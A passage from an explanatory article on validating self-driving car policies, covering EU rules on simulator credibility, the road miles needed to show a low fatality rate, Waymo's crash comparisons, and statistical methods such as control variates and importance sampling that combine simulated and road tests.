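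Adapting a policy to the simulator has a drawback for evaluation, because the adapted policy is not the one that will drive the car and may depend on details that real cameras don't produce. Developers can use the adapted policy to find the cause of a failure and then confirm the result with the original policy on the road.

### How regulators judge a simulator

A regulator who accepts simulated evidence needs some reason to trust the simulator. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. Manufacturers may use simulation to support an application if they can show that it is credible. The regulation considers five properties:

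- **Capability:** what the simulator can model, and what risks come with using it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real measurements.
- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are.
- **Usability:** what training its users need, and how well the manufacturer manages its use.
- **Fitness for purpose:** how suitable it is for the conditions in which the vehicle will drive and for the kind of assessment.

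The manufacturer must document the software versions, the team's expertise, the origin of the data and the known limitations, and consider what would happen if the simulator were wrong. It must also check the code for errors, vary the inputs to see which ones affect the results, compare simulated results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

The regulation sets no general pass mark for agreement between the simulator and the road. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds and must justify them for its use of the simulator. DriveEnv-NeRF, for example, might be credible for ruling out policies that would fail on the real vehicle, but not for estimating how often a good policy succeeds. A manufacturer that reports a single average, like Waabi's, would also need to report the number of tests, the spread of the results and the conditions they covered. This flexibility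 makes sense because the gap depends on the policy and the situation, but it means that two manufacturers can satisfy the rules with quite different evidence.

The European rules closely follow guidelines from WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations. WP.29 set June 2026 as its target for adopting worldwide rules on automated driving based on the same guidelines. It prepared two parallel texts because the United States and China are not part of the agreement under which countries in Europe and elsewhere recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

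## Combining simulated and road tests in one estimate

Even when a simulator is credible, the public mainly wants to know how often a car will hurt someone on a real road. Road driving can show this directly, but only over impractically long distances, as Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

### Miles without a death

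Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher than F, testers need a distance over which a car with exactly that rate would avoid killing anyone only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F).

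With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. For rates this small, the formula is almost the same as n = 3/F. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Proving that a car is safer than human drivers takes much more driving. If its true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, 5 billion miles would give an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% lower injury rate.

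*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the 5-billion figure, because about 43 people would die over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to work. It matters when a fleet has had only a few deaths. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, then gives these distances:

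| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 580 million |
| 5 | 960 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet covers about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes less than a year and a half, but driving 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

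Waymo has driven close to the 275 million miles in the formula, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo publishes no separate comparison with human drivers for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. It does publish comparisons for less severe outcomes. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
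|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Even the first row is strong evidence, despite having only three crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and the upper end is still 85% below 58.

The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and raises the injury figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. It can't adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night.

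Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human figure, but its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it, at 88 against 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. If most of them were other drivers running into a Waymo car, as seems likely, NAVSIM doesn't count the most common type of Waymo injury crash.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The data covered four cities from 2021 to 2024, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin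 was higher than that of human drivers.

A good driving record in one setting is weak evidence of good driving in another. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) describes a recall in November 2026, after Waymo cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed this fault.

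### Old miles and new software

The 271 million miles include every software version that has driven without a human driver. Waymo pools the versions because smaller samples give less certain results, and notes that studies of automatic braking also group different products together. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but a developer about to release a new version needs to know how safe that version is. Waymo uses a separate set of checks for each release.

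Suppose a single version drove for a whole quarter, or 50 million miles. If it doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about 67 instead of 34, and Waymo would notice. If it doubled the rate of crashes causing serious injury or death, the fleet would have about one instead of 0.55, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. Even if nobody died, the data would be compatible with a death rate of 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the 2013 national rate.

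*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, points out that nobody would put a car on the road without extensive precautions, so engineers already have some confidence in it before road tests begin. Their confidence after safe driving depends heavily on that starting point. Suppose a new version is either five times safer than human drivers or three times as dangerous. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50% to 18% if earlier evidence left the two equally likely, or from 10% to 2.4% if it already favoured the safer kind. According to the message, later research also allows for changes to the car, but strong claims remain hard to prove.

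### Correcting for luck with a simulator

A team that has just changed its policy has few road drives with the new version, but it can simulate that version in thousands of scenes from older recordings. *Sim2Val* combines the two kinds of result using control variates, a statistical method in which a measurement that is easy to collect helps to correct one that is hard to collect.

Suppose 100 road drives with the new version average 4 hard brakes an hour. The simulator always shows half as many hard brakes as the road, so it averages 2 on the same 100 drives. On another 900 recorded scenes from the same streets, it averages 1.8. The 100 road drives seem to have been slightly harder than usual, so the road average of 4 is probably a little high.

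In general, let F_i be the road result of drive i, G_i the simulated result of the same drive, and G′_j the simulated result of an additional scene j. With n paired drives and k additional scenes, the estimate of the road average is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (F_i − βG_i) + (1/k) Σ βG′_j.

The first part is the road average minus β times the simulated average for the same drives. The second part adds back β times the simulated average for the additional scenes. The best value of the coefficient β is

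β = k/(k + n) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G).

Cov(F, G)/Var(G) is the slope of the line that best predicts the road result from the simulated one, and it is 2 in the example. The factor k/(k + n) reduces β because the average over the additional scenes is uncertain. With 900 additional scenes and 100 pairs, β is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the estimate is 4 − 1.8 × 2 + 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.64. The team would have found the same average by driving all 1,000 scenes on the road if 100 of them averaged 4 and the other 900 averaged 3.6.

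With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) · (1 − k/(k + n) · ρ²) · Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between road and simulated results. Without any correlation, this is Var(F)/n, the variance from road drives alone. With a very large number of additional scenes, it approaches (1 − ρ²) · Var(F)/n.

The estimate in the example is right even though the simulator is wrong by a factor of two. If the paired drives and the additional scenes come from the same streets and conditions, the simulated average is the same for both groups, apart from chance, so the two terms with β cancel on average, however inaccurate the simulator is. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low. Estimating β from the same drives does add a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is usually much smaller than the random error. A team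 can avoid this bias by estimating β from separate data.

The method needs paired runs, made as described in the previous section, and additional scenes that represent the same driving. Suppose the 900 additional scenes came from a collection of near misses, where the simulator gives an average of 5 hard brakes. The estimate would be 4 − 3.6 + 1.8 × 5 = 9.4, which is far too high. This is a real risk because developers tend to save interesting recordings. The Sim2Val paper acknowledges that test data often favour such scenes and that its theory doesn't cover this.

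### One hundred and thirty-eight intersections

NVIDIA tested the method with 138 road events at intersections, a simulated copy of each, and 781 additional simulated events. One measure was the distance to the nearest other vehicle, for which the correlation between road and simulator was 0.995. The formula predicts a variance reduction of

781/919 × 0.995² = 0.84.

NVIDIA measured a variance reduction of 82.9%, which is probably the source of the "up to 83%" that the company gives for AlpaSim. Based on the measured variances, the team would have needed 807 events instead of 138 to get an equally precise estimate from road driving alone. With the formula's slightly larger reduction, they would have needed about 870.

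The estimated average distance fell from 10.56 to 9.59 (presumably metres), and its 95% confidence interval narrowed from about ±2.0 to ±0.8. The corrected value is well inside the wider interval, so the 138 road events probably happened to include more open intersections than usual. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs and 423 additional events, the variance of the same measure fell by 69.5%.

Even with a correlation of 0.995, the distances on the road and in the simulator typically differed by 1.2 metres after the best straight-line correction. This follows from the distances' standard deviation of about 12 metres, since 12 × √(1 − 0.995²) = 1.2. That difference hardly matters for an average of about 10 metres, but it could decide whether a car passes a cyclist safely or hits one. The correlation is high mostly because distances vary widely between events, and an intersection with distant traffic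 on the road also has distant traffic in the simulator.

With perfect correlation, 781 additional events would have cut the variance by 85%, so a better simulator would have cut it only slightly more. Simulating 10,000 additional events would have cut it by nearly 98%.

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between the road and the simulator. Suppose a road event costs 100 times as much as a simulated one and the budget would pay for 100 road events. *Sim2Val* gives a formula for the best division, which leads to these numbers:

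| Correlation | Paired road events | Additional simulated events | Road events needed for the same precision without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 450 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 83 | 1,630 | 360 |
| 0.995 | 50 | 4,940 | 2,500 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the simulator is barely worth the trouble.

### When the simulator doesn't match the road

The team also tested a four-legged robot whose policy had learned to walk in simulation. They measured how far its movement over two seconds differed from the commanded speed and direction. Across 200 paired runs, the correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07. Adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%.

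The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62 on the remaining pairs, but the 50 training runs no longer counted towards the average. In the best version, which used 40 pairs for training, the variance fell by 6% overall. *Sim2Val* equates this with 38% more real tests, but a 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

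A learned correction helped more in a test on nuPlan, where a simulation with non-reactive traffic served as a low-compute substitute for one with reactive traffic. At intersections, 565 pairs and 1,320 additional non-reactive runs reduced the variance by up to 22%, and by up to 35% with a trained network. A test that ranks policies badly can therefore still be useful here, because it only has to show which scenes are harder for a given policy.

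### Averages instead of crashes

Control variates work well for averages of things that happen in every drive, such as the distance to other vehicles, but they can fail for crashes. If none of the 138 road events ends in a crash, then every F_i is 0, so the covariance and β are also 0. The estimated crash rate is then 0, however many crashes the simulator produces.

When the road tests include some failures, the simulator has to fail in the same scenes to make the combined estimate much more precise. In the earlier example of 100 paired drives, the road and the simulator each had ten failures, but only two of them were in the same scenes. The correlation is then 0.11, so even an unlimited number of simulated scenes would reduce the variance by only 1.2%, although the simulator's overall failure rate is correct.

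The driving result has other limits. Each event gave the policy only eight seconds to drift off course, and a high correlation over eight seconds doesn't imply one over a long drive. NVIDIA also tested only one policy. A changed policy needs new pairs, because the old ones describe how the simulator and the road compared for the old policy.

### Learning from earlier versions and other countries

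Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, deal with the problem of old pairs by training a network to predict a policy's result from a scene. The network, f, can learn from earlier versions, other countries or simulators. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/m) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ (F_i − f(x_i)).

The first part averages the network's predictions over m scenes from the place where the policy will drive. The second part corrects this average using n scenes in which the team measured the policy's result. If the network's predictions are always 2 too low, the first part is 2 too low and the second part adds 2. Old data can therefore improve the predictions without counting as evidence about the new policy.

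The correction works only if the network has not trained on the results used to correct it. Luo and colleagues divide the measured scenes into, say, four groups, train on three and correct with the fourth, then rotate the groups until they have used every scene for correction.

They tried the method on a small planner trained on NVIDIA's PhysicalAI data:

- **From the United States to Germany:** the planner had trained on American drives, and the team wanted its average final displacement error in Germany. The network learned from American results and a limited number of German ones, and then made predictions for 86,848 German scenes. The variance was 15 to 20% lower than with the measured German results alone, which is worth about 18 to 25% more measurements.
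- **From earlier versions to the current one:** the team trained six versions of the planner on growing amounts of data. It had 1,000 results for each of the first five versions but only 200 for the last, plus 257 scenes without results. The measure was the distance from the human's path after three seconds of closed-loop driving in AlpaSim. The variance fell by 38.4%, as if the team had tested the last version on about 325 scenes.

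Neither case measures driving on a road. The German case estimates an open-loop error, and the other uses AlpaSim in place of road tests. Luo and colleagues used real outcomes only in a test where a robot arm stacked blocks. They combined 100 real attempts with 5,000 simulated ones to estimate the arm's success rate.

A predictor can also make the estimate worse if its weight isn't adjusted. In the test with successive versions, an older method that used a learned predictor without this adjustment nearly tripled the variance, because 257 scenes were too few to average out the predictions. With an adjusted weight, the same method reduced the variance by about 34%.

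### Simulating dangerous moments more often

To estimate crash rates, developers can use importance sampling, the same reweighting as in off-policy evaluation, but applied to situations instead of the driver's actions. They simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and give each result a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is how often situation x occurs on the road and q(x) how often it occurs in the test, the estimated crash rate over N simulated drives is

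(1/N) Σ c(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where c(x_i) is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in one of every 100,000 drives, and the policy crashes in a tenth of these drives and in no others. The crash rate is then one in a million drives. To see 25 crashes, enough for a standard error of about 20%, a developer would have to simulate 25 million ordinary drives. If half of the simulated drives contain such a cut-in, 500 drives are enough. The developer then weights each crash by the cut-in's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.00002/500, which is again one in a million.

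The estimate depends on knowing how often the dangerous situations occur. If cut-ins were three times as common as the developer assumed, the true crash rate would be three times the estimate. The estimate also misses dangers that the developer didn't think of. If the policy also crashed in one of every 100,000 ordinary drives, the test's 250 ordinary drives would almost certainly include no such crash, even though that rate is ten times the estimate. Any errors in the simulator also remain, because there are too few real crashes to correct them by pairing simulated and road tests.

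Waymo has published a simpler test that uses only dangerous situations. Researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. The result suggests that the cars could prevent many deaths, but it is not a crash rate, because the test includes only situations in which human drivers had caused a fatal crash and leaves out any new kinds of crash that the software might cause.
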